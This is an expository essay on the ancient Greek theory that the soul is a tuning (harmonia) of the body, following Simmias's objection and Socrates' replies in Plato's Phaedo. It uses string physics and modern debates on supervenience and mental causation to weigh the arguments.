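# The Mind as a Harmony of Bodily Parts, and Whether Such a Mind Could Govern

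## The claim that the mind is a tuning of the body

The harmony theory of the soul is an ancient Greek account of what makes a body alive and able to think. In this theory, the soul is to the body as a tuning is to a lyre. It is a state of the bodily parts that lasts only as long as they stay properly adjusted to one another. Caston (1997), in *Epiphenomenalisms, Ancient and Modern*, traces the theory's first certain appearance to Plato's *Phaedo*, a dialogue about the last day of Socrates' life. There Socrates' Theban companion Simmias raises it as an objection to the belief that the soul survives death. Part of Socrates' answer is that a tuning follows the parts of its instrument, while the soul leads the body and often opposes it. Aristotle and his students took up that contrast, and philosophers still disagree, in much the same terms, about whether and how minds make anything happen.

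"Soul" translates the Greek *psychē*, which covers more than "mind". Caston lists growth, reproduction, digestion and breathing among the processes that Greek writers assigned to it. *Platon und die Seele* (Corcilius, Männlein and Meister, 2026) distinguishes three main roles for the soul in Plato's dialogues: it is the source of movement and life, it knows and desires, and it is the moral agent that can become good or bad. Plato also makes the rational soul a ruler, responsible for which desires arise in a living body and which of them prevail. The main difficulty in treating the soul as a state of the body is explaining how it could still rule.

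### What a Greek tuning was

The Greek word for a tuning is *harmonia*, which comes from a verb for fitting things together. Caston connects its early use with bolts and pegs, and from there it could easily have extended to the pegs of a stringed instrument. Liddell, Scott and Jones, in *A Greek-English Lexicon*, also record it for a particular scale or mode, for music in general and, by metaphor, for concord between people. Its resemblance to the English "harmony" is misleading. Szychowski (2023) points out in *El alma como ἁρμονία en la objeción de Simmias en Fedón 85e* that harmony in the modern sense, several notes sounding together in simple proportions, corresponds to a different Greek word, *symphōnia*.

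A *harmonia* typically joins opposed things. The philosopher Heraclitus spoke of the *harmonia* of the bow and the lyre, where string and frame pull against each other, and in myth Harmonia is the daughter of Ares, the god of war, and Aphrodite, the goddess of love. A tuning in this sense is a balance between forces that keep pulling. This idea was easy to extend from strings to bodies, because Greek writers often thought of the body as a mixture of hot, cold, wet and dry. They called a mixture in due proportion a *krasis* (blend). Simmias uses *krasis* and *harmonia* side by side, and later writers continued to treat the two as equivalent.

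A tuning is also different from a melody. A melody is a sequence of sounds that an instrument produces, and it ends when the player stops. A tuning is a condition of the instrument, and a silent lyre can have it. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who commented on Aristotle around AD 200, made the same distinction between a cithara's being in tune and its making a sound. The distinction matters a good deal to Caston because a melody is an effect of the strings and a tuning is not, since the strings are in tune as soon as they are tightened correctly.

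### Two strings a fifth apart

Physics supplies the exact relation between strings and tuning. The lowest note of a stretched string has the frequency

f = (1/2L)√(T/μ)

where L is the string's length, T its tension and μ its mass per unit of length. The derivation is short, and Macmillan's *Frequencies for a standing wave on a string* gives the steps. A wave travels along the string at a speed of √(T/μ). In the lowest mode of vibration the string holds half a wavelength, so the whole wave is 2L long, and speed divided by wavelength is frequency.

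A string 50 centimetres long, weighing one gram per metre, sounds at 200 cycles per second under a tension of 40 newtons, because waves travel along it at 200 metres per second and the wavelength is one metre. In an identical string at 90 newtons, the waves travel at 300 metres per second and the frequency is 300 cycles per second. The two notes form a fifth (C up to G, for instance), the musical interval with a frequency ratio of 3:2. The ratio of the tensions is 9:4 because frequency is proportional to the square root of tension.

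The same two notes can be produced in other ways. If both strings are under a tension of 40 newtons and one is shortened to a third of a metre, its frequency is again 300 hertz, and the lengths are in the ratio 2:3. If the lengths and tensions are kept equal, using a lighter string of four ninths of a gram per metre gives the same frequency.

It took a long time for anyone to work out correctly how a string's tension affects its pitch. In an ancient legend, Pythagoras hung weights of twelve and eight units from equal strings and heard a fifth. Those weights would actually produce frequencies in a ratio of about 1.22:1, which is closer to a third. The Linda Hall Library's *Vincenzo Galilei* reports that Galilei, the astronomer's father, tried it with weights over pulleys and found that a fifth needs a ratio of 9:4 and an octave 4:1. He concluded that no single set of numbers in the material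 uniquely defines consonance.

The example illustrates two ideas on which the later argument depends. One is *supervenience*. The length, tension and mass of a lyre's strings determine its tuning, so two lyres alike in all those respects cannot differ in tuning. Similarly, mental properties supervene on physical ones if no two events, actual or merely possible, could be alike in every physical respect and yet differ in a mental one. The relation need not hold in reverse. Doubling both tensions in the example, to 80 and 180 newtons, raises both notes but preserves the fifth.

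The other idea is *multiple realisation*, the occurrence of the same higher-level state in physically different systems. Unequal tensions, lengths and masses can all realise the same musical fifth. Caston goes further, noting that a lyre and a reed instrument can share a tuning although one has strings and the other a column of air. If minds are like tunings in this respect, creatures with quite different bodies could be in the same mental state.

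### Composite, structure or sound

Even in its Greek sense, "harmony" could mean at least three things: the tuned strings and frame together, their structure, or the sound they make. Taylor (1970), in *The Arguments in the Phaedo*, counted at least four shades of meaning and warned that the arguments for and against the theory change depending on which one is used.

Scholars disagree about what Simmias means. Iwata (2020), in *The Attunement Theory of the Soul in the Phaedo*, takes him to mean that the soul is just the body in a certain state, so Socrates can quite naturally call the tuning a composite. The classicist H. B. Gottschalk thought that Simmias must have the lyre's sounds in mind when he describes the *harmonia* as invisible and divine. Christopher Rowe replied that there is no real shift of meaning, because being in tune, for a lyre, is the same thing as being able to make those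 sounds. Rowe's answer seems better, and it fits the formula, which gives the frequency at which a string would vibrate whether or not anybody plucks it.

"Structure" is also ambiguous. It may mean the ratio 3:2 as a piece of arithmetic, or the state of a particular lyre whose strings embody that ratio. Szychowski argues that Simmias can only mean the state of the lyre. Simmias needs an example of something that perishes, and a ratio between numbers survives the smashing of any instrument. A ratio also can't vary in degree, as a lyre's tuning can.

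Whether "harmony" means the tuned composite, its sound or its structure affects whether a harmony can cause anything. A tuned composite plainly has effects, since it has weight and its strings pull on its frame. Its sound also has effects, at least on the air and the ear. It is much less obvious that the structure does, because the separate strings may do everything a tuned lyre does, without its being in tune ever contributing.

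### Four positions on the mind

Philosophers have given four broad kinds of answer to the corresponding question about minds. Caston sorts them by how the mental depends on the physical and whether the mental, as such, causes anything.

*Substance dualists* hold that the soul is a thing in its own right, which could exist without a body. Socrates defends this view in the *Phaedo*. Caston reads him as rejecting supervenience, since he allows the same total state of the body to go with different states of the soul. Socrates also thinks the soul moves the body.

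*Epiphenomenalists* hold that nothing happens because of the mental as such. Caston reduces the classical, nineteenth-century form of the view to two claims: physical events cause all mental events, and mental events cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives a slightly weaker definition, which denies only that mental events have physical effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the work of the engine. If one brain event causes both a feeling and the next brain event, the feeling will regularly go with the next event, and it may even be true that the next event would not have happened without the feeling. But the feeling no more causes that event than a falling barometer causes a storm.

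The main appeal of this view comes from *physical completeness*, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If a non-physical decision could move a muscle by its own power, the body would undergo a change that no physical force was enough to produce.

Epiphenomenalism also has a contemporary form, in which each mental event is a physical event and has effects like any other. But it has none of those effects in virtue of being mental. If a lyre in the Phrygian tuning falls off a shelf and dents the floor, the fall of a tuned lyre causes the dent, but the lyre's weight explains it and the tuning is irrelevant. Contemporary epiphenomenalists think that the mental side of an event is always irrelevant in this way. They hold that the mental supervenes on the physical, whereas the classical form held that the body causes mental events as something additional.

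*Reductionists* identify mental properties with physical ones. Supervenience follows trivially, and mental properties keep their causal powers because they are physical properties. Multiple realisation is the familiar obstacle. If a mental state can occur in very different bodies, it is hard to say which physical property it is. The strings suggest a way round this. Strings tuned a fifth apart can differ in their ratios of tension or length, but their frequencies are always in the ratio 3:2, and a disposition to vibrate at a given frequency is as physical as weight. This does not show that pain or belief has a comparable common measure. In 1997, Caston took it as generally acknowledged that mental properties are not physical ones.

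*Emergentists* agree that the mental supervenes on the physical, but they think it has causal powers that the parts' own powers do not supply. They hold that some effects occur in virtue of a mental property and that some of those effects have no complete physical cause, so they reject physical completeness. They usually accept *downward causation*, in which a property of a whole affects its parts, as when a person's decision moves their muscles. (Caston also applies the term to mental causes of further mental events.) Their view does not require a nonphysical agent acting from outside, or anything that appeared late in history, since properties emerge at a level of organisation rather than at a date. In Caston's terms, mental powers are irreducible but not basic. Physical conditions determine which mental powers a creature has, but physical powers alone do not account for everything it does.

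| Position | Does the body's state fix the mind's? | Does anything happen because of the mental as such? | Is the physical causally complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism (as in the *Phaedo*) | No | Yes | No |
| Classical epiphenomenalism | Bodily events cause mental ones | No | Yes |
| Contemporary epiphenomenalism | Yes, by supervenience | No | Yes |
| Reduction | Yes, by identity | Yes, as a physical property | Yes |
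| Emergentism | Yes, by supervenience | Yes | No |

The harmony theory could be a form of contemporary epiphenomenalism, reduction or emergentism, and Caston finds nothing in what Simmias says that decides between them. The theory commits its supporters to supervenience, which excludes the dualism of the *Phaedo*. It also excludes classical epiphenomenalism, because a tuning is a state of the strings, not a product of them.

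### What supervenience leaves open

Even if the strings determine the tuning, it does not follow that the strings alone cause every effect. Caston insists that which properties vary together is a separate question from which of them cause a given effect.

Supervenience alone does not rule out a tuning that adds a force of its own. Two strings at tensions of 40 and 90 newtons pull with a total of 130. Suppose a further law of nature made any two strings tuned a fifth apart, as these are, pull with one newton more than the sum of their tensions, for a total of 131. Lyres with identical strings would still have the same tuning and the same total pull, so supervenience would hold. Yet the extra newton would be due to the tuning, since it would also appear in a pair of strings with equal tensions and lengths in the ratio 2:3, and would vanish if either pair went slightly out of tune. Real lyres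 do not behave this way, but one has to measure them to know it.

A critic might answer that physicists would add the new law to physics, so the tuning's special power would turn out to be physical. Caston replies to a similar objection that one can reasonably reserve the term "physical law" for laws that hold even where nothing of the higher kind exists. A law about fifths would not qualify by that standard. But the standard is partly a decision about where physics ends, and anyone who already believes that all the sciences are ultimately one science will put that boundary elsewhere.

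The case for a powerless mind therefore needs a premise about causation, usually physical completeness. If certain nerve impulses are enough to raise an arm, and the wish to raise it is not a physical property, then either the wish does nothing or the arm's movement has two causes, each sufficient without the other. The second option does not help much, because the arm would have gone up without the wish. Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher most closely associated with this reasoning, developed it into the exclusion argument.

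Taylor thought the main value of Socrates' arguments against Simmias was that they exposed a conflict between physical determinism and the soul as an autonomous agent. If emergentism is at least coherent, that conflict is less direct than it looks, because a mind might depend on the body for its every state and still affect what the body does. Coherence would not settle whether any mind is actually like that, and the dispute since Plato's time has centered on whether something determined by its parts can also direct them.

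## Simmias's lyre and Socrates' first two replies

Plato's *Phaedo* (in Fowler's 1914 translation) takes place in an Athenian prison in 399 BC, on the day Socrates is to drink hemlock. Phaedo, who was there, describes it to his friend Echecrates. Socrates faces death calmly because he expects his soul to survive it, and Simmias and his fellow Theban Cebes want to know why he believes this. By the middle of the conversation they agree with him that the soul exists before birth. But they think this is only half of what he has to prove, since the soul could still scatter on leaving the body. Socrates teases them for fearing that the wind will blow it away, especially if someone dies in a gale.

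### The affinity argument

Socrates responds with what scholars call the affinity argument, which infers how long the soul will last from what it resembles:

1. Composite things are liable to come apart, and things without parts are not.
2. Things that never change are most probably without parts, and things that keep changing are composite.
3. Beauty itself, equality itself and the other Forms (the perfect standards that beautiful or equal things fall short of) never change, and nobody can see them. Horses and cloaks change constantly, and people can see and touch them.
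4. The soul is invisible, like the Forms. When it thinks by itself, without the senses, it grasps them and becomes steady.
5. The soul by nature rules the body, as the divine rules the mortal.
6. So the soul is most like what is divine, immortal, uniform and unchanging, and the body is most like the opposite.
7. So the body is liable to dissolve quickly, and the soul to be "entirely indissoluble, or nearly so".

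He adds that even a corpse lasts a good while, and an Egyptian mummy almost indefinitely. If the perishable part of a person lasts so long, it would be strange for the soul to vanish at the moment of death.

Resemblance is weak evidence, because two things can be alike in several respects and differ in another. Iwata thinks Plato knew this and meant the argument more to soothe than to prove. Socrates introduces it as a charm for the frightened child inside his friends, and he hedges its conclusion with "or nearly so", which leaves room for a soul that outlasts many bodies but eventually wears out. Cebes goes on to suggest this, comparing the soul to a weaver who wears out many cloaks but dies before the last one wears out. Simmias has a more radical worry, that the soul may be the first thing to perish.

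### A tuning that dies before its lyre

Simmias objects that anyone could give the same argument about a lyre. Its tuning is invisible, incorporeal, beautiful and divine, while the frame and strings are bodies, composite and earthy. If someone smashes the lyre or cuts its strings, the tuning is gone, though the pieces may last for years. Yet by Socrates' reasoning the tuning must still exist somewhere, because the perishable wood and strings remain, and something akin to the divine could not perish before them.

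Simmias can make this point without believing that the soul is a tuning. He needs only one example of something that has the features Socrates appealed to but still perishes first. Manuwald (2011), in *Welchem Logos kann man noch vertrauen*, distinguishes this use of the lyre, in which a tuning is a property of an instrument, from the theory Simmias states next, in which the soul is a mixture of the body's ingredients. Socrates' replies mostly address the mixture theory.

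Socrates could have objected that the soul resembles the divine more closely than a lyre's tuning does. The tuning drifts, so it is not especially like the unchanging Forms, and it has no knowledge. It also does not rule the lyre. The affinity argument counts the soul as divine because it rules the body, whereas Simmias, on Iwata's reading, calls the tuning divine because it is beautiful. This objection would not make the affinity argument succeed, because Socrates never specifies how closely a thing must resemble the divine to be indestructible. But he does rely on the difference in ruling in his last reply, where he argues that a tuning cannot lead its own parts.

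### The soul as a blend

Simmias then says that he and others do believe something of this kind. Hot, cold, dry, wet and similar things keep the body strung and hold it together, and the soul is the blend and tuning of these ingredients when they are mixed well and in the right proportion. If illness slackens the body or stretches it too tight, that proportion is lost and the soul must perish immediately, however divine it is, although the body's remains last until someone burns them or they rot.

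This turns one of Socrates' own observations against him. He had thought that because a corpse lasts so long, it would be absurd for the soul to perish sooner. But if the soul is a proportion among ingredients, we should expect the corpse to outlast it, just as a lyre with one slack string is out of tune but still has all its wood.

Simmias words his view more narrowly than he needs to. Manuwald points out that Simmias speaks of one right mixture, not a range of acceptable ones. Simmias also describes the soul only as what keeps a body alive, and does not explain what makes one soul better than another. Both omissions matter when Socrates turns to virtue.

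Phaedo remembers that the objections dismayed everyone in the room and made them wonder whether they could trust any argument. Echecrates interrupts to admit that the tuning theory has always strongly attracted him. Before replying, Socrates warns his friends against *misology*, the hatred of argument that people develop when they trust arguments too readily and then see them fail.

### Philolaus or common belief

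Several scholars trace the theory to Philolaus of Croton, who lived from about 470 to 385 BC and probably wrote the first book by any Pythagorean. Simmias and Cebes had heard him in Thebes, and an ancient biographer says Echecrates was his pupil. Jonathan Barnes accepts the connection, and Caston thinks it possible, though the evidence is sparse. Sedley (1995) makes the fullest case in *The Dramatis Personae of Plato's Phaedo*. He thinks Plato was making a point by choosing speakers from a school famous for its belief in immortality, whom Socrates still has to persuade of it.

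According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philolaus* (2003), Philolaus explained the world as "unlimiteds" and "limiters" fitted together by *harmonia*. Unlimiteds are continua with no structure of their own, such as fire or time, and limiters give them structure. His main example was the musical scale, in which the ratios 2:1, 3:2 and 4:3 mark off the octave, the fifth and the fourth within the continuum of sound. He also believed that an embryo is purely hot and that its first breath after birth cools it.

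Sedley combines these ideas into an account in which heat is an unlimited, the cold of the breath limits it, and the soul is the resulting balance, which an animal has to renew by breathing for as long as it lives. The Greek verb for this cooling, *katapsychein*, resembles *psychē*, and Sedley thinks that Philolaus derived the word for soul from it. Drinking and excretion would maintain the balance of wet and dry in a similar way. This account of the soul is very close to the one Simmias gives.

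The attribution to Philolaus is still a reconstruction. The only ancient writer who credits him with the theory is Macrobius, some eight centuries later, who also credits Pythagoras and may have inferred the attribution from the *Phaedo*. Aristotle, who probably knew Philolaus's book, attributes the theory only to "many" people. A bigger difficulty is that Pythagoreans believed that a soul passes from one body to another, whereas Simmias brings in the tuning precisely as something that perishes with its body.

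The two beliefs can be held together. Sedley suggests that a structure could pass between bodies as data pass from one computer disk to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that the soul that migrates is a separate, small tuned thing in the heart, which sets up the balance of hot and cold in each new body and survives the loss of that balance. Iwata thinks neither proposal helps much with the dialogue. Plato treats it as obvious that a soul of the kind Simmias describes dies at once. And if the soul that existed before birth were something other than the tuning, Socrates' reply from recollection would not count against Simmias's view.

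Iwata argues instead that the theory was a commonplace among educated people with a materialist outlook. Simmias says he accepted it for the same reason most people do. Earlier in the day he agreed without hesitation that death is the separation of the soul from the body, which would be odd for someone committed to the tuning theory.

Book X of Plato's *Laws* also contains a close parallel. The main speaker, an Athenian, complains of a doctrine that everything, including the soul, comes from fire, water, earth and air when opposites such as hot and cold happen to fit together and blend. He uses the same words for fitting and blending as Simmias does. He says the doctrine has spread to practically the whole human race and led young people into atheism.

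Sedley answers the evidence from the *Phaedo* by taking the remark about most people as Simmias's explanation that he accepted the theory because it was popular, and the quick agreement about death as one of several signs that Simmias is too credulous. Manuwald reads the remark as a comment on method. On this reading, Simmias had accepted the theory merely because it was plausible, as most people accept most things, so the remark is no evidence of how many people held it.

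In *Philolaus and the Attunement Theory in Plato's Phaedo*, Iwata allows that Philolaus may have held an attunement theory of the soul and denies only that the *Phaedo* is evidence that he did. This seems the safest position. Sedley shows that the theory would have suited Philolaus, but the passage in the *Laws* shows that people could think this way without a Pythagorean teacher. Another possibility, proposed by H. B. Gottschalk, is that Plato improvised the theory for the dialogue. Manuwald sees much in favor of this proposal, since it would explain why the objection has two parts.

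### The reply from recollection

Socrates starts from something his friends already believe. They have accepted that learning is recollection. On this view, people can see that two sticks fall short of perfect equality only because they already know what perfect equality is, and they must have gained that knowledge before birth. He then argues as follows:

1. Learning is recollection, so the soul existed before it entered the body.
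2. If the soul is a tuning, it is a composite of elements strung together in the body.
3. No composite can exist before the things that make it up. In a lyre, the frame, the strings and their untuned sounds come first, and the tuning arrives last and perishes first.
4. So if the soul is a tuning, it did not exist before the body.
5. So the soul is not a tuning.

The argument is valid, and Simmias concedes at once. He keeps recollection because he thinks it rests on a sound argument from the existence of the Forms, whereas the harmony theory had only seemed likely to him.

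The reply from recollection can only persuade people who already believe that the soul existed before birth. Anyone else can reverse the argument. If the soul is a tuning, and no tuning exists before its instrument, then the soul did not exist before birth and learning must be something other than recollection. The young atheists of the *Laws* would have readily accepted this conclusion. A Pythagorean who believed in rebirth would have found the reply much more awkward, so its success partly depends on who held the theory.

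Someone who accepts that the soul existed before the body might still defend Simmias's view by identifying the tuning with a ratio, which can exist without an instrument. But as Taylor saw, any number of things can have the same ratio, so everyone whose elements stood in that ratio would have the same soul. Simmias has to mean the state of one particular body, as Szychowski also argued, and that state cannot exist before the body does. In *Misology and the Soul as a harmonia* (2023), David Ebrey argues that Socrates, too, has something concrete in mind, and takes the tuning to be the fitted-together composite rather than its formal structure.

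Simmias could also reply that a tuning has to come after the things it tunes, but not necessarily after the body it is in now. If tunings can pass between bodies like data between disks, his soul might have existed earlier in someone else. His soul would then be older than his body, but it would not have had the kind of prior existence he agreed to, because in the recollection argument, souls gain their knowledge apart from any body. A tuning could not exist between bodies, since there would be nothing for it to be the tuning of, just as data can survive the destruction of a disk only if there is a copy on another one.

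### The reply from degrees of tuning

Simmias has now withdrawn the theory, but Socrates goes on to attack it without relying on recollection. This argument is much harder to follow. Hicken (1954), in *Phaedo 93 a 11–94 b 3*, found neither the meaning of its opening questions nor their place in the reasoning at all obvious. It can be set out like this:

1. If one tuning were more tuned than another, it would be more of a tuning.
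2. No soul is more of a soul, or less of one, than another.
3. So if souls are tunings, no soul is more of a tuning than another, and none is more tuned.
4. If souls are tunings, virtue must be a tuning in the soul and vice a lack of tuning.
5. So no soul is more virtuous or more vicious than another.
6. Strictly, no soul has any vice, because something that is entirely a tuning contains no discord.
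7. But some souls are good and others are bad.
8. So souls are not tunings.

Socrates draws out the absurdity by remarking that the souls of all living creatures would be equally good.

The step from souls to tunings already needs a charitable reading. Socrates seems to infer that no *tuning* is more of a tuning than another from the claim that no soul is more of a soul than another. This does not follow. If every soul is a tuning, the equality of souls shows only that the tunings that are souls are equal. David Gallop, who translated the dialogue, pointed out that Plato's text lacks this restriction. Manuwald thinks readers should supply it from the context.

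A more serious difficulty is what "more tuned" means. It most naturally means "nearer to the correct tuning". The two identical strings described earlier are tuned a fifth apart, at 200 and 300 cycles per second, a ratio of 1.5. If the tension of the upper string drops from 90 newtons to 85, the string sounds at about 292, and the ratio is 1.46. At 89 newtons it sounds at about 298, and the ratio is 1.49. The pair is out of tune in both cases, but closer to a fifth at 89 newtons.

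If being more tuned means being closer in this way, then tunings come in degrees, and Socrates could have stopped much sooner by arguing that souls are not tunings because souls do not come in degrees. Hicken reports that the ancient commentators Themistius and Philoponus thought Socrates was claiming that tunings come in degrees. Olympiodorus took the opposite view, though he later qualified it. Socrates commits himself to neither view, since he adds "assuming that to be possible".

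The harmony theorist can reply that two things may pass a test equally even if one comes closer to the ideal. Suppose musicians count the two strings as in tune whenever the upper one is within two cycles per second of 300. A pair at 200 and 299 then counts as in tune just as much as a pair at 200 and 300, although only the second has the exact ratio. Similarly, every living body might have a soul because its blend falls within the range that supports life, and souls could still differ within that range. Simmias cannot give this reply as his theory stands, because it allows only one right mixture, but a small change to the theory would let him.

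Gallop raised a related objection to the claim that a tuning has no share in discord. The claim holds if "a tuning" means a correctly tuned state, but not if it means any of the ways an instrument can be tuned, such as the Dorian or the Phrygian. The Phrygian tuning is no less a tuning than the Dorian, and a listener might reasonably think one of them better than the other. Manuwald replies that Simmias did mean a correctly tuned state. That is a fair reading of Simmias's words, although a harmony theorist who thought there were several healthy blends would have good reason to prefer the broader meaning.

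Socrates himself mentions another way to understand "more tuned". He asks whether virtue is a second tuning inside the soul, which is already a tuning, and Simmias does not know what to say. If virtue is a second tuning, the argument fails between steps 3 and 5. All souls would be equal in the tuning of their bodily elements, but only some would have the further order, perhaps among desires, that makes a soul good. Similarly, each lyre in a group can be perfectly in tune with itself while the group is badly out of tune, because the players started from different notes.

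Taylor defended the harmony theory by arguing, roughly, that no soul, good or bad, is more of an ordering of bodily elements than any other, but that these orderings may differ in how well they arrange the soul's own components. Manuwald objects that Simmias's soul is a single correct blend, and it is hard to see what further components it could have. He also notes that Plato describes virtue as a *harmonia* of the soul in the *Republic*. But the soul there has elements that may or may not agree, which implies that it is not itself a tuning.

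Manuwald is right about what Simmias says, and the point exposes a gap in the theory. If the soul is just the blend, and every living body has exactly the same blend, then all souls are alike and none can be better than another. So a harmony theorist has to allow that living bodies can differ in ways that give people different characters. This is reasonable, since healthy people plainly differ in their bodies, but Simmias doesn't include it in the theory he presents.

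The premise about virtue is even weaker. Socrates himself proposes that virtue is a tuning and vice a lack of one, and Simmias agrees only that supporters of the theory would presumably say something of the sort. They might equally say that virtue is a matter of habit or knowledge, or, as Manuwald suggests, that the same person could behave well or badly while the blend stayed constant. Character could still depend on the body in that case, if it depended on some bodily fact other than the blend. Socrates measures the theory against his own (or Plato's) conception of virtue and never asks whether the theory's supporters had one of their own.

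### Strato on high and low tunings

Strato of Lampsacus, the third head of Aristotle's school, defended the harmony theory, and Caston identifies this argument from degrees as the one he was answering. Strato was a persistent critic of the *Phaedo*, and *Strato of Lampsacus as a reader of Plato's Phaedo* (Baltussen, 2015) examines his attack on its account of the soul. Only one sentence of his defence survives, in a late commentary: just as one tuning is higher or lower than another, one soul is sharper or duller than another. The Greek word *oxys* meant both "high in pitch" and "quick", so the comparison came more easily in Greek than in English.

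This is a good reply because tunings can be equally tunings, and equally well tuned, and still differ in another respect. Doubling the tension of both strings raises the notes but preserves the interval, so the higher pair is just as much a fifth as the lower one, yet the two pairs sound quite different. If souls are tunings, they too can be equally souls and still differ. Socrates had considered only the degree to which a thing is tuned and overlooked its pitch.

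Strato could have thought this a poor argument against the claim that the soul is a tuning without believing the claim himself. His reply also doesn't account for virtue as it stands. It explains how one soul can be cleverer than another, but a thief can be as clever as an honest person. To answer Socrates' example fully, Strato would have had to find some feature of tunings that corresponds to good character, or deny that character is a matter of tuning.

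## Socrates' argument that a tuning follows its parts while the soul leads them

In his last reply to Simmias, Socrates argues that a tuning only ever follows the strings it belongs to, whereas a soul leads the body and often opposes it. Plato splits this argument in two. Socrates first gets Simmias to agree about what composite things can do, then gives the argument from degrees, which concerns good and bad souls, and only then uses the earlier agreement. Manuwald thinks this order has more to do with rhetoric than with proof, since it puts the two conclusions side by side and makes the theory look as if it has been refuted twice.

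### The argument step by step

With its halves put back together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A tuning, like any other composite, cannot be in a different state from the things that make it up.
2. It cannot do or undergo anything other than what they do or undergo.
3. So a tuning does not lead the things that make it up, but follows them.
4. So it cannot move, make a sound or do anything else in opposition to them.
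5. Of all the things in a person, it is the soul that rules, especially if it is wise.
6. The soul often opposes the body's feelings. It draws a hot and thirsty person away from drinking, and a hungry one away from eating.
7. So the soul leads and opposes the very things that make it up, according to Simmias's theory.
8. So the soul is not a tuning.

Socrates dwells longest on the soul's mastery of the body. Sometimes the soul is harsh, as in athletic training and medicine, and sometimes it only threatens or advises. It talks to desires, passions and fears as if it were one thing and they were another. His example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, where Odysseus, home disguised as a beggar, lies awake while the maids slip out to sleep with the suitors who have taken over his house. He is angry enough to kill the maids at once, but that would ruin his plans, so he strikes his chest and tells his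 heart to endure, because it has borne worse.

Plato has Socrates ask whether Homer could have written those lines if he had thought of the soul as a tuning, led by the conditions of the body. Simmias is sure Homer could not. Cebes had expected the theory to be hard to answer, and he is astonished that it fell at the first attack.

The argument depends heavily on what "follow" means. Caston points out that the Greek verb indicates consequence, so that given one thing, another must hold. The first need not cause the second. A tuning follows its strings in this sense because once their tensions, lengths and masses are fixed, the tuning is fixed too.

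Theodor Ebert, who translated the dialogue into German, objected to the third step. If a composite and its components are always in the same state, that alone does not show which of them leads. Manuwald accepts the logical point but thinks Socrates is relying on what he established earlier, in the reply from recollection, that the frame and strings come first and the tuning last. This gives the relation a direction, but the parts can come first without being in charge, just as a club can expel a member who existed before it did.

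If a tuning can never oppose its parts, Socrates needs only one real case of a soul opposing them to show that the soul is not a tuning. This is consistent with his earlier description of souls that mostly give in to the body. Obdrzalek (2024), in *Platonic Dualism Reconsidered*, collects the passages from the *Phaedo* in which a life of bodily pleasure leaves something heavy and earthy attached to the soul, which drags it back into another body after death. Socrates allows for such souls when he says that the soul rules, "especially if it be a wise one".

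### Two readings of what Socrates is attacking

Caston thinks that Socrates is attacking supervenience. Let G be a total state of someone's body, complete to the last detail, and let F be some state of the soul, such as consenting to drink. On Caston's reading, Socrates believes both of these:

- (i) With the body in G, the soul could be in F.
- (ii) With the body in exactly the same state G, the soul could fail to be in F.

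Of a musical instrument, he believes something quite different:

- (iii) Necessarily, whenever the instrument is in G, its tuning is in F.

Here G and F stand for a total state of the instrument and a state of its tuning. With ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", (ii) is ◇(G ∧ ¬F), which is equivalent to ¬□(G → F), so (ii) would be false if (iii) also held for bodies and souls. The first statement adds that G doesn't rule out F either, so the body's condition is compatible with both F and ¬F.

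Socrates argues that if the soul is a tuning, mental events supervene on physical ones, but they do not, so the soul is not a tuning. The argument is valid, but it depends on the claim that mental events do not supervene on physical ones. Caston calls Socrates' evidence for that claim controversial and says the argument will prove little if Socrates has nothing better to offer.

Inner conflict is a more elaborate example than an argument against supervenience needs. Two people with exactly similar bodies but different thoughts would be enough. Caston suggests that Socrates may have chosen conflict because it could also support the conclusion that body and soul are two things. If the body favors drinking while the soul opposes it, and a single thing cannot do both at once, then body and soul must be distinct. Plato does not give that argument in the *Phaedo*, but it would have suited his dualism.

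Ebrey instead takes the tuning to be the fitted-together composite, like the tuned lyre itself. In *Misology and the Soul as a harmonia*, he concludes that Socrates is not attacking a supervenience theory or epiphenomenalism, contrary to what scholars often say. He thinks Socrates' replies bring out basic ethical features of the soul that such a composite could not explain. The affinity argument could explain them, because it made the soul akin to the unchanging Forms.

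Ebrey (2023), in *Plato's Phaedo*, which contains that chapter, also connects the replies with a method Socrates describes later in the dialogue. The method is to examine a view thoroughly on its own terms before accepting it, to avoid trusting it too soon and then coming to hate all argument. This would explain why Socrates keeps arguing after Simmias has given in.

Socrates speaks of "a harmony or any other composite thing" and of the elements that make it up. This wording favours Ebrey on one point, and it also fits Iwata's view that the soul, for Simmias, is just the body in a certain state.

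Caston and Ebrey disagree less about epiphenomenalism than they appear to. Caston agrees that the powerlessness of the mental is not yet an issue in the *Phaedo*, and he credits Aristotle with raising it. Supervenience is harder to exclude. If the soul is simply the bodily parts fitted together, then two people who are alike in every part, and in how the parts fit, cannot differ in their souls. Ebrey could reply that this is only a consequence of the theory, and that Socrates never singles it out. That seems right as a description of the text, in which Socrates talks about wholes and parts. But Caston's schema still describes what would have to be true for the argument to succeed, because a soul that did no more than its bodily parts did could not vary while they stayed the same.

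On one reading, the opening premise says that a composite can only be in states that each of its parts is in. That would rule out tunings, since two strings can be a fifth apart although neither string is a fifth apart from anything by itself. Ebert accuses Socrates of a fallacy because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, and Manuwald agrees that Socrates overlooks this. Caston reads Socrates more generously, as comparing the compound with the aggregate of its constituents and denying that it has any property the aggregate lacks. That makes the premise much more plausible, but it no longer supports Socrates' conclusion.

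### Opposing one part and opposing the total

The claim that a composite does only what its parts do can be about each part separately or all of them together. When two strings sound at 200 and 202 cycles per second, the sound swells and fades twice a second, which neither string does alone. So the claim is false if it means each part separately, but true, at least in this case, if it means the parts together.

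The claim that a composite cannot oppose its parts is ambiguous in the same way. If what the parts do together is what the composite does, then the composite cannot oppose all of them acting together. But Socrates needs the stronger claim that it cannot oppose any one of them, and this does not follow.

Suppose two things influence whether a body drinks. A thirst signal pushes towards drinking with a strength of 5, and a learned inhibition, perhaps from a doctor's warning, pushes against it with a strength of 7. The body drinks if the total is above zero. Here the total is 5 − 7 = −2, so it does not drink. The body as a whole has acted against its thirst, which is as strong as ever, but not against its parts taken together, because their combined push was against drinking. If the thirst rises to 8, the total becomes +1 and the body drinks.

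These numbers are made up, and only experiments can show how brains restrain an urge. The example assumes only that parts of a body can push in opposite directions, which a harmony theorist already believes. The parts of a lyre also pull against each other. A string under a tension of 90 newtons would spring back to its slack length if released, but the frame holds it with an equal force. As long as the lyre is in tune, the instrument holds every string against that string's own pull.

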